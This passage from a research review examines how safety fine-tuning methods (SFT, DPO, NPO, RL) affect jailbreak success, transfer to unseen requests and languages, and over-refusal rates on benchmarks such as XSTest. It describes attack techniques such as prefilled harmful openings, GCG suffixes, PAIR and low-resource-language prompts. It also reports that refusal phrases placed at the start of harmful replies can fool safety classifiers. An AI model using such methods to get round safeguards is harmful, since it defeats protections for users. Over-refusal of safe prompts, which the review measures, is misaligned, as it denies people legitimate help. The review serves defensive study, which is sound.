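| NPO-based | 1.0 / 0 | 1.7 / 0.8 | 26.0 / 15.0 | 0 / 0 | 760,000 / 590,000 | 7.2 / 29.6 |

Under hand-written jailbreaks, SFT left attack success at 27.3% for Mistral and 54.3% for Llama, while the NPO-based method reduced it to 1.7% and 0.8%. For Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, attack success was 40.1%, 22.7% and 22.9% after SFT, and 0.6% or less after NPO-based training. Scores on general tests of knowledge and helpfulness hardly changed. Most of the attack rates come from 100 requests each, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

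### New requests and new jailbreaks

Penalty training did better in this experiment mainly because it resisted jailbreaks, not because it carried over better to new subjects. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against SFT on training requests 23.2% of the time for Mistral and 56.0% for Llama, about as often as on unseen requests. The NPO-based rates on training requests were 1.5% and 0.1%. Both kinds of training carried over from old requests to new ones with little loss, but SFT didn't carry over from plain requests to jailbroken ones, even when it had trained the model to refuse the same request in plain form.

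SFT may also have had too little training here. After SFT, Llama still gave harmful answers to 16% of the plain training requests, compared with 20% for the baseline, and Mistral did so for 25%. Neither model reliably learned the refusals it was trained on, so both are weak examples of refusal imitation.

*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO on three older models. The SFT models learned the refusals, and none complied with a training request that came without a jailbreak. But jailbreaks worked against them far more often than against the DPO models. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on the training requests and on one of two sets of new requests.

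| Model | SFT, training requests | SFT, new requests | DPO, training requests | DPO, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1 | 66.1 | 6.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.1 | 71.5 | 8.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 34.6 | 39.1 | 12.7 | 14.5 |

Attack success was far lower after DPO than after SFT in every case, but that doesn't mean DPO transferred better. Vicuna's attack success rate was 15.7 points higher on new requests than on training requests after DPO, and 9.0 points higher after SFT. For Llama 2, the increase was larger after SFT, although its SFT rate on the other set of new requests was only 34.6%.

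### How unlikely the harmful answers became

To check whether the harmful answers themselves had become unlikely, Zhang and colleagues took harmful answers by the uncensored Llama 3 and measured their perplexity under each trained model. For an answer of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For Llama after SFT, perplexity on harmful answers to unseen requests was 1.74, so a typical token had a probability of 57%, almost the same as in the baseline. After NPO-based training, that probability was about one in 590,000.

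Attacks mostly succeeded less often when harmful answers had higher perplexity, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good defense has to make harmful answers sufficiently unlikely. But the relation is loose. DPO with a large β raised Llama's perplexity on these answers only from 1.71 to 2.2, yet the success rate of attacks that prefill the start of the answer fell from 87% to 12%. In a 300-token answer, that rise could come from eight tokens becoming roughly 10,000 times less likely while the other 292 stayed the same, so blocking an answer at a few points may be enough to stop many attacks. Mistral's perplexity was nearly 800 times higher after DPO with a small β than after circuit breakers, but PAIR attacks succeeded at least as often.

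The perplexity test also makes transfer more likely, because the same uncensored model generated the harmful answers for both training and testing. The two sets share that model's writing style as well as harmful content.

### Do harmful answers resemble one another more than jailbreaks do?

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the similarity of the answers that different jailbreaks are designed to elicit. A model that has learned to refuse plain requests may still comply with disguised ones, but penalizing some harmful answers makes the others less likely too.

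As evidence, the researchers plotted the original models' activations at the last token of each request or answer. Plain harmful requests clustered together, and adding jailbreaks moved them into new clusters. Harmful answers clustered separately from harmless ones, even with the requests removed.

This is weak evidence for a concept of harm. The plots use t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two and preserves close neighbors better than overall distances. The harmless answers were to harmless questions, so they differed from the harmful answers in subject as well as harmfulness. Harmless answers about weapons or crime would have helped to separate the effect of subject from that of harmfulness. The plots also show the models before safety training, so they can't establish that the penalty acted through the clusters.

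The explanation for disguised requests doesn't cover prefilled openings. After SFT, Llama gave harmful answers to 17% of unseen requests in plain form and to 88% with a prefilled opening. Llama's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so adding an opening after the request doesn't change the activations on the request itself. The higher rate therefore can't be explained by the request looking unfamiliar. A better explanation is that penalties train positions inside harmful answers and SFT doesn't, but the experiment didn't include the control that would test this, SFT on refusals that follow a harmful opening.

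The NPO-based method also imitates refusals, so the researchers tried it without the refusal term. Both models then answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. When the researchers dropped the harmless conversations from training, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, fell from 6.78 to 3.23. RMU and circuit breakers reached low attack rates without imitating refusals, but models trained with circuit breakers often replied to jailbreaks with nonsense.

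The results for DPO depended heavily on β. Lowering β from the large value to the small one cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks against Llama from 24.1% to 0.2%, but raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 35.6%. Variants of DPO also differ. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one variant scored 46.67% for safety under an automated attack and another scored 81.82%. A single comparison of SFT with DPO is therefore weak evidence about penalties in general.

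### Where the ripple effect stopped

After NPO-based training, PAIR still succeeded on 26% of unseen requests for Mistral and 15% for Llama. Many of these successes involved open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that people with disabilities are a burden on the economy. Zhang and colleagues attribute these successes to "dispersed" harmful knowledge. They compared two harmful answers to a bomb-making request with two articles minimizing the Armenian Genocide's death toll. The bomb-making answers shared materials and steps, while the articles relied on different arguments. Penalizing one such article may do little to suppress another.

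PAIR also succeeded on 17% of the training requests for Mistral and 14% for Llama. Training had penalized harmful answers to those same requests, so the failures can't be due to a new subject.

The researchers then attacked the NPO-trained Llama with 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark covering 16 categories of risk drawn from regulations and company policies. Many failures involved implicit harm, as when a request to sort profiles by nationality produces a biased result. These included most failures in the categories for discrimination, hate and harm to children. In others, the harm depended on context or policy. For example, instructions for building a chemical sprayer may be harmless or dangerous depending on who wants them.

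The penalty worked best where harmful answers share steps, which suggests that it suppressed something narrower than a general concept of harm, such as instructions for wrongdoing. Suppressing the general concept should have made hateful and discriminatory text unlikely along with bomb instructions. The policy-dependent failures are weaker evidence against a general concept, because people also disagree about whether those answers are harmful.

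### Effects on harmless answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the penalty had damaged related harmless knowledge. They had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions close to the penalized material. One was about legal uses of a VPN, a tool that had appeared in a penalized answer about illegal downloads. After NPO-based training, Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%.

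This counts against the crudest surface-level account, in which words such as "VPN" become unlikely everywhere. But the test is limited because the harmless answers explained how things work or listed lawful uses, so they didn't closely match the wording and layout of the harmful ones. The researchers also judged whether the answers were useful, which doesn't show how far their probability had dropped.

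On XSTest, the NPO-trained Llama refused 29.6% of the safe prompts, compared with 5.2% after circuit breakers and 4.0% in the baseline. Llama had probably kept the knowledge but become quicker to refuse when a request contained alarming words. Imitating refusals doesn't explain this on its own, because SFT used the same refusals and its rate was only 4.4%. The penalty may have moved probability from the usual openings of helpful answers to refusals. Mistral refused 7.2% after the same training, so the side effect varies a lot between models.

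### Imitation depends on what the model imitates

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) tested four models against 20 kinds of jailbreak. Adding DPO after SFT on refusals lowered average attack success from 30.2% to 3.8% for Mistral-7B and from 9.2% to 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The DPO stage also added training and data, so the penalty on harmful completions may not explain all of the drop.

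The researchers also trained models to imitate refusals that explained step by step why the request was harmful. Attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 26.0% of the time on average after training on ordinary refusals, 9.1% after ordinary refusals and DPO, and 7.6% after refusals with reasons. In the other three models, ordinary refusals and DPO led to fewer successful attacks than refusals with reasons, but adding reasons always lowered the rate. For Mistral-7B, reasons lowered it from 30.2% to 6.6% without any penalty on harmful completions.

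Imitated refusals can also spread much too far, and how far they spread depends strongly on the harmless examples in the training mix. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, SFT with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples in the mix cut an uncensored Llama 3's harmful compliance on three benchmarks from at least 80% to under 2%, but the model then refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the harmless examples with 248 that closely resembled the harmful training requests reduced refusals of mathematics to about 1%, while harmful compliance rose to between 2% and 8%.

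The effect of DPO can carry over to longer prompts than those used in training. In *Safety in Batches?* (2026), researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that placed one harmful question in a batch of five. Attack success then fell to zero on batches of twelve, even when the harmless questions came from categories absent from training. This shows that the training transfers when the questions around a harmful one change, but it doesn't show whether the training transfers to new kinds of harm.

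### Reinforcement learning

RL also penalizes some of the model's own answers. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared RL with SFT and DPO, starting from the same checkpoint of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and using the same prompts and about the same amount of compute. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the RL models safer but had little effect on the SFT and DPO models.

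DPO's weak result here may come from how the researchers built its answer pairs. They ranked eight answers by reward and paired better ones with worse ones, so a rejected answer didn't have to be harmful. They also added a term that trained the model to imitate the preferred answer.

Averaged over four attacks, RL without written reasoning gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than SFT with reasoning. RL with reasoning gave the best results. When the reasoning kept its proper format, PAIR attacks failed 94.5% of the time against the RL model with reasoning and 73.0% of the time against the SFT model.

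SFT with reasoning did beat RL without reasoning under GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Kim and colleagues suggest that this has to do with format. Under attack, a reasoning model sometimes wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then a safe final answer. The evaluation scored only the final answer, which for a model without reasoning was its whole output.

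In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two reasoning models with SFT and with RL on the same prompts. They then measured refusal rates on AIR-Bench, the benchmark that revealed gaps in the ripple effect. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate rose from 26% to 59% with SFT and to 66% with RL. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 40% to 51% with SFT and to 58% with RL. With other SFT datasets, the DeepSeek model's rate after SFT ranged from 25% to 41%, so the choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. The study didn't include targeted jailbreak attacks, where penalties have shown their largest advantage.

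At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changed what the training judged. Refusal training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable. The model o3 refused one request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but fully answered another that asked for the same details in more neutral language. The new method instead grades the answer, with the reward

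$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between zero and one. A severe violation has a safety score of zero and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new reward was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. This supports the idea that judging answers works better than judging requests when the user's intent is unclear. The comparison doesn't measure transfer to untrained harms, because the training already covered a wide range of safety categories.

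### A model that DPO did not make safer

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that complied with nearly all harmful requests. The attempts used pairs from a public dataset, pairs of the model's own answers, and about 28,400 pairs from third parties, but none reversed the harmful compliance.

After the second attempt, the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests when it wrote freely, although its training metrics had looked good. DPO software normally reports a "reward" for each answer, which is β times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. The margin between the rewards of refusals and harmful answers reached 1.03, and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly. Menezes and colleagues point out that the margin compares two fixed texts and doesn't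 measure which first word the model will produce.

The reported numbers also suggest that the penalty was very weak. The refusals had a reward of 0.85, which was 1.03 higher than that of the harmful answers, so the harmful answers must have had a reward of about −0.18. With β at 0.1, this means the log-probability of a whole harmful answer fell by only about 1.8, making it about six times less likely. In the ripple-effect experiment, the NPO-based method made a typical token more than 300,000 times less likely for Llama. The refusals in the Portuguese experiment became about 5,000 times more likely, but a refusal that started out at one in a billion would still be very rare.

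Supervised fine-tuning on 1,539 refusals, mixed with harmless examples, then raised the refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests from roughly 1–3% to 97.2%. The final model also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. An earlier version, trained with a smaller share of general data, had refused half of the harmless requests in a small test.

The models' behavior before the penalty may explain much of the contrast with the ripple-effect experiment. Zhang and colleagues' Llama baseline already avoided harmful answers to 75% of plain unseen requests, so penalizing compliance could shift probability to refusals that were already likely. The Portuguese model almost never refused, so penalizing one harmful answer would mostly have made other compliant answers more likely.

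## Could shared openings and wording explain the transfer?

Harmful answers to unrelated requests often start the same way. "Here are some steps" can introduce advice on running an illegal brothel or on sabotaging a laboratory, so penalizing the brothel answer also makes the sabotage answer less likely. One very unlikely token makes a whole answer very unlikely. A model that had only stopped writing "Here are some steps" could therefore look safe on every subject in a test set.

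This explanation works only if a few opening words strongly influence what a model writes next, and there is good evidence that they do.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

The early evidence comes from Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the chat versions 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

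The researchers then gave openings like these to the base versions, which had no safety training. Base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied opening, and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that instructions seldom follow an apology, so safety training could get most of its effect just by making the apology likely.

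To find out whether it had worked that way, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$ and compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's at every position $k$. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

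The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero where the two models make the same predictions. $D_k$ was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were much like the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment". Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer harmfully 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given its first forty.

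*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for SFT and DPO. If this holds in practice, DPO may suppress little beyond the opening of a rejected answer, even though it penalizes every token.

Measurements suggest that DPO does suppress tokens past the opening of an answer, and that the strength of this effect depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token in 200 rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 on the paper's scale after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that presents the training data in stages.

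### Training refusals after a harmful opening

Models trained with penalties may resist jailbreaks better than models trained to imitate refusals only because penalty training also trains them at positions inside harmful answers. Qi and colleagues trained a model to imitate refusals at those positions, a control that the ripple-effect experiment lacked.

They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training cases, the refusal followed the request as usual. In the other half, it followed the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ chosen at random between 1 and 100. The safety part of the loss was

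$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

A typical example begins with the first step of a bomb recipe and then switches to "I cannot fulfill your request." The researchers also trained the model to keep its original answers to harmless instructions. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
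| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The loss only makes refusals more likely, with no penalty on harmful answers. Training with it still made the model much harder to attack and moved its predictions inside harmful answers further from the base model's. So when DPO or NPO beats ordinary refusal imitation, the reason may be where in the answer the training takes place, and lowering the probability of harmful answers may add little.

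The experiment leaves open whether penalties add anything, because it had no penalty-trained model for comparison and started from a model that already refused nearly all plain requests. GCG still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time. Against the NPO-trained Llama of Zhang and colleagues, GCG succeeded on only 4% of unseen requests, but that was a newer model tested on different requests.

### What an apology does to a base model

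An experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* shows how much a reply's opening words can affect a model's behavior without any change to its weights. The researchers gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, fixed the first words of the reply, and sampled eight continuations per prompt. WildGuard, a safety classifier, then labeled each reply for refusal and, separately, for harmfulness. The table gives percentages.

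| Opening supplied | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3 | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

Without an opening, Olmo refused unsafe prompts about ten times as often as safe ones. With "I'm sorry" as the opening, it refused nearly everything, including a question about how to stop a Python process, so the apology largely overrode the model's assessment of the request. The two versions of "Okay," differ only in the punctuation and spacing before the word, but their rates of harmful replies differ by a factor of about 200.

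WildGuard read the supplied words along with the rest of the reply, which may have inflated the effect of the apology. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested safety classifiers like WildGuard by putting refusal phrases at the start of harmful replies. All seven models in its results labeled some of those replies harmless. The paper also found no replies in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, that were both refusals and harmful.

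The base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B reacted to "I'm sorry" much as Olmo did, but "Okay" after a blank line made them refuse unsafe prompts less often. The effect of an opening can therefore vary between models, and the same paper traces these effects to training data. In experiments on mathematics, "Okay" led Olmo to reason carefully. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout one stage of its training text. When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited text solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. An opening can therefore control a broad behavior because of the text it appeared with in training, regardless of what the word means.

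### The same word before harmful and harmless answers

Zhang and colleagues report the probabilities of individual tokens before and after NPO-based training of Llama-3.1-8B. "Here" did not become unlikely everywhere, though it should have if penalty training worked only by suppressing openings.

| Request | Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an illegal brothel (training request) | "Here" | 0.354 | 0.00000000002 |
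| Cause leaks at a high-security laboratory (unseen) | "Here" | 0.230 | 0.00000000002 |
| Business etiquette in Japan (harmless) | "Here" | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Smuggle a bomb through an airport (unseen) | A token in "Use a False ID" | 0.153 | 0.0000002 |
| Hire a hitman (unseen) | "criminal" | 0.510 | 0.00004 |

"Here" became about 14 billion times less likely before the answer about the laboratory, but its likelihood barely changed before the answer about etiquette. The suppression therefore depends on context, not just on the word.

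The opening also accounts for very little of the total suppression. In a 300-token answer, a fall of that size in one token's probability raises perplexity by about 8%, but perplexity on unseen harmful answers rose about 340,000-fold. When attackers supplied the opening, the NPO-trained models still gave no harmful answers. If the models had lost only their ability to open such answers, they should have continued from the supplied text.

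The numbers fit better with a broader surface-level account, in which the penalty works through wording anywhere in the answer. The training answers included "Use a Fake ID", in instructions for buying a handgun illegally, and the similar step in the airport answer became almost 900,000 times less likely. "Criminal", which Zhang and colleagues describe as a harmful expression new to the model, became only about 12,000 times less likely. So in these examples, the probability fell most for tokens with close matches in the training answers, as we would expect if the penalty worked through wording. But the researchers picked the examples as illustrations, and three tokens are too few to establish a trend.

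The fall in the probability of "criminal" is also weaker evidence for a concept of harm than it seems. After training, that word had a probability of about one in 24,000, while a typical token in an unseen harmful answer had a probability of about one in 590,000, and most tokens in any answer are ordinary words. Training had apparently shifted probability toward different text, such as a refusal, which makes every word of the harmful answer unlikely, whether or not it is related to crime.

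It is still unclear what in the context triggers the change. Training combined the penalized answers with harmless conversations, in which many answers probably open with "Here". The model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the two groups. Harmfulness separates them, but so do words such as "illegal" and "bomb" and phrases such as "without getting caught". The laboratory request and the etiquette question differ in both harm and vocabulary, so comparing them can't show which the model uses.

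### Separating harm from vocabulary

Lookalike prompts test whether a model reacts to harm or to wording. XSTest, for instance, pairs killing a Python process with killing a person. A model would refuse only the second if it reacted only to harm, but would treat both alike if it reacted only to the word "kill".

Real models fall in between. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones, so alarming words influenced its refusals but couldn't have been their only basis. Its refusal rate also depended on how a safe prompt resembled an unsafe one. Llama 2 fully refused 28% of Röttger and colleagues' 25 homonym questions, in which a word like "coke" has a harmless meaning, but 96% of the questions that are safe only because of their setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. In those questions, "kill someone"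 keeps its usual meaning. Llama 2 mostly recognized the setting and refused anyway, which a reaction to single words doesn't explain well.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also varied wording among harmful requests. It compared four groups of 120 prompts, sorted by whether they were harmful and whether they contained trigger words from a fixed list or otherwise sounded alarming. The table shows refusal rates for two small chat models.

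| Prompts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% | 66% |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 100% | 59% |
| Harmless but alarming | 59% | 12% |
| Harmless and plain | 8% | not given |

SmolLM2's refusal rate differed by 7 points between harmful requests with and without trigger words, and by 47 points between harmful requests without trigger words and harmless ones that sounded alarming. Qwen refused every harmful request, so its results could not show whether vocabulary had an effect on those requests. The harmless groups came from two different datasets, so the gap between 59% and 8% probably overstates the effect of alarming words.

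Changing a single word gives a cleaner test. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. The meaning of the prompts stayed the same, so these refusals depended partly on vocabulary.

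The same researchers also appended an unrelated harm word to 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. This evidence is less clear because the extra word can change what the user seems to be asking for. In a related test on harmless prompts, the models treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of refusals.

Training on refusals can create such links between words and refusal. In the five-word experiment from *Refuse without Refusal*, adding a refusal statement only to training answers to requests containing "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless questions about shooting from 88% to 72%. Compliance with "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed or rose slightly. Targeting any one of those three words lowered compliance with its own questions by 6 to 12 points. But compliance with "money" questions fell whichever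 word the researchers targeted.

Even an opening unrelated to refusal had a similar effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations of why requests were harmful, without a refusal statement, and it complied with 71% of XSTest's safe prompts. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", compliance fell to 44%, close to the 39% with a refusal statement. The repetition of an opening seems to matter more than its content. However, these experiments all used imitation training, and training with penalties may not create the same links.

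### What over-refusal can and cannot show

Over-refusal is the usual evidence that safety training teaches a model to react to vocabulary, but it may only show that the model has become more cautious. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's default instructions, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, while full refusals of unsafe ones fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%. Both tests used the same weights, so what the model had learned about harm and vocabulary was unchanged, and only its readiness to refuse differed.

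Llama refused more of XSTest's safe prompts after NPO training, and the same two explanations are possible. The penalty may have tied refusal to alarming words, or it may have made the model refuse on weaker signs of harm of any kind. Refusal rates on the matching unsafe prompts would help distinguish the two, but Zhang and colleagues report results only for the safe prompts.

A low rate also proves little. Röttger and colleagues point out that XSTest can reveal weaknesses but that a good score doesn't establish general strength. Its prompts are single English questions of ten types, and developers can add similar questions to the training data.

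Over-refusal tests also miss changes in the wording of answers. Suppose a character in a spy novel explains, in numbered steps, how to get past a checkpoint with a false ID. If the penalty suppressed wording, that passage should have become unlikely even when the request contains nothing alarming. The refusal rate wouldn't reveal this, because the model could agree to write the scene and then write it differently.

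## Does the suppression carry over to languages absent from training?

Safety training in English can make harmful text in other languages less likely, but how much depends on the kind of harm and on how well the model handles the language. Translation is a useful test because it keeps a text's meaning but replaces most of its tokens. "Here are the steps" and its Korean translation have no letters in common, so any suppression that carries over must come mostly through the layers before the final one. If training had only suppressed certain English strings, the model would be as harmful in Korean as before.

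The test can't fully rule out surface patterns, because translations can still share numerals, layout, names and loanwords with the original. Translation also preserves both word meanings and the overall meaning, so transfer could come from a general concept of harm or only from the meanings of particular words. A failure to transfer is even harder to interpret, because the model may understand the other language poorly.

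### Training in English, testing in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to make base models less likely to write toxic text (insults, threats or obscenities). They trained the models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation to reject and a non-toxic one to prefer.

The researchers then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated their toxicity from zero to one. The table shows how often at least one continuation passed 0.5, averaged over the languages.

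| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models remained more toxic, probably because of how the researchers trained them. They updated every weight in the two small models. In the larger ones, they trained only adapters, small sets of added weights that made up less than 2% of the parameters. When they trained BLOOM-1.7B both ways for the same number of steps, the adapter version stayed more toxic. The table therefore doesn't show that transfer weakens with size.

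The 17 languages included Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean and Russian, which don't use the Latin alphabet. If even two languages had stayed at mGPT's original average, the new average would have been at least 5.5%. The actual average was 3.9%, so the training did more than suppress English strings.

General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the suppression in other languages. Their text became somewhat less fluent, and the median perplexity of mGPT's output, measured with another model, rose from 18.7 to 23.7. But BLOOM-7.1B's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages barely changed. The training may, however, have taught a style that carried over between languages. After one hateful prompt, the trained mGPT continued like a news report in both English and Spanish.

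The transfer may not depend on DPO's penalty on toxic text. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports transfer from supervised fine-tuning alone. It finds that transfer works better between languages with similar scripts and for languages with a larger share of the pretraining data.

### Neurons that work in several languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined mGPT's MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token position separately. Leaving out some details, the output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

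$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j f(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the incoming activation vector and $f$ is a fixed function. The key vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate neuron $j$. When activated, the neuron adds its value vector $v_j$ to the model's activations, which makes some tokens more likely.

The researchers trained a toxicity probe on English comments and picked the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. The probe was 94.3% accurate, but about 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would have been about 90% accurate.

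Many of the 36 neurons became active on toxic prompts in many languages and also promoted words in multiple languages. One value vector, for example, promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, German and Russian, among others. After DPO in English, the neurons' average activation fell in all 17 languages.

Directly lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in mGPT's MLP layers, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content made continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

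These interventions show that a few neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works only through those neurons. One could test that by restoring the neurons' original activations in the trained model and measuring how much of the toxicity returns.

It is also doubtful that the neurons represent harm. Li and colleagues labeled the 36 neurons by the words each one promotes, and assigned no toxic theme to 16 of them. The others had themes such as propaganda, crime and sexual content. One of the "sexual content" neurons mostly promotes ordinary words for women and girls, so turning it down could suppress harmless text too. English training may therefore have suppressed a collection of topics in other languages rather than a general concept of harm.

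### Related languages and pretraining data

Transfer was strongest in languages that mGPT represented similarly to English. To measure the similarity, the researchers took 200 toxic prompts in each language and checked how often the model's internal representation of a prompt matched that of its English translation. This match rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in toxicity, so it accounted for about half of the variation in that drop between languages. In three other models, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

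This fits the idea that suppression carries over to other languages through shared representations, but Romance and Germanic languages scored best on both measures. They share the Latin alphabet and many related words with English, which could improve both the matching and the transfer.

Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, so sharing a script with English isn't enough. These four had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, which may be why the model aligned them poorly with English.

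Unlearning is closer to a pure penalty than safety training is, which makes it a point of comparison, but the research mostly concerns facts and stereotypes, and its results conflict. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly stays within one language, with partial transfer between similar ones such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also finds that transfer depends on script, language family and pretraining coverage.

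In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese made the targeted knowledge almost inaccessible in every language tested, but strong forgetting often came with broad damage to the model. After NPO in Arabic, one model scored 0.596 in Arabic on knowledge it was supposed to keep, but only 0.030 on average in other languages. A drop in harmful text in a new language is therefore good evidence of transferred suppression only if the model can still produce harmless text in that language.

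### Refusing harmful requests in other languages

Refusal has been less reliable in some languages, especially low-resource ones, for which little training text exists. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports early tests of GPT-4 with malicious prompts. In low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo, 25% to 38% of the relevant answers were harmful, compared with at most 2% in high-resource languages.

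Training directly in low-resource languages didn't solve the problem. Shen and colleagues translated safety data into five high-resource and five low-resource languages and fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on all of it. The rate of harmful answers fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource group and from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource group. With RL from human feedback added, the low-resource rate was 78.0%. They attribute the problem to too little pretraining data in these languages. So a failure to refuse in Hausa doesn't show that safety training in English taught only English wording.

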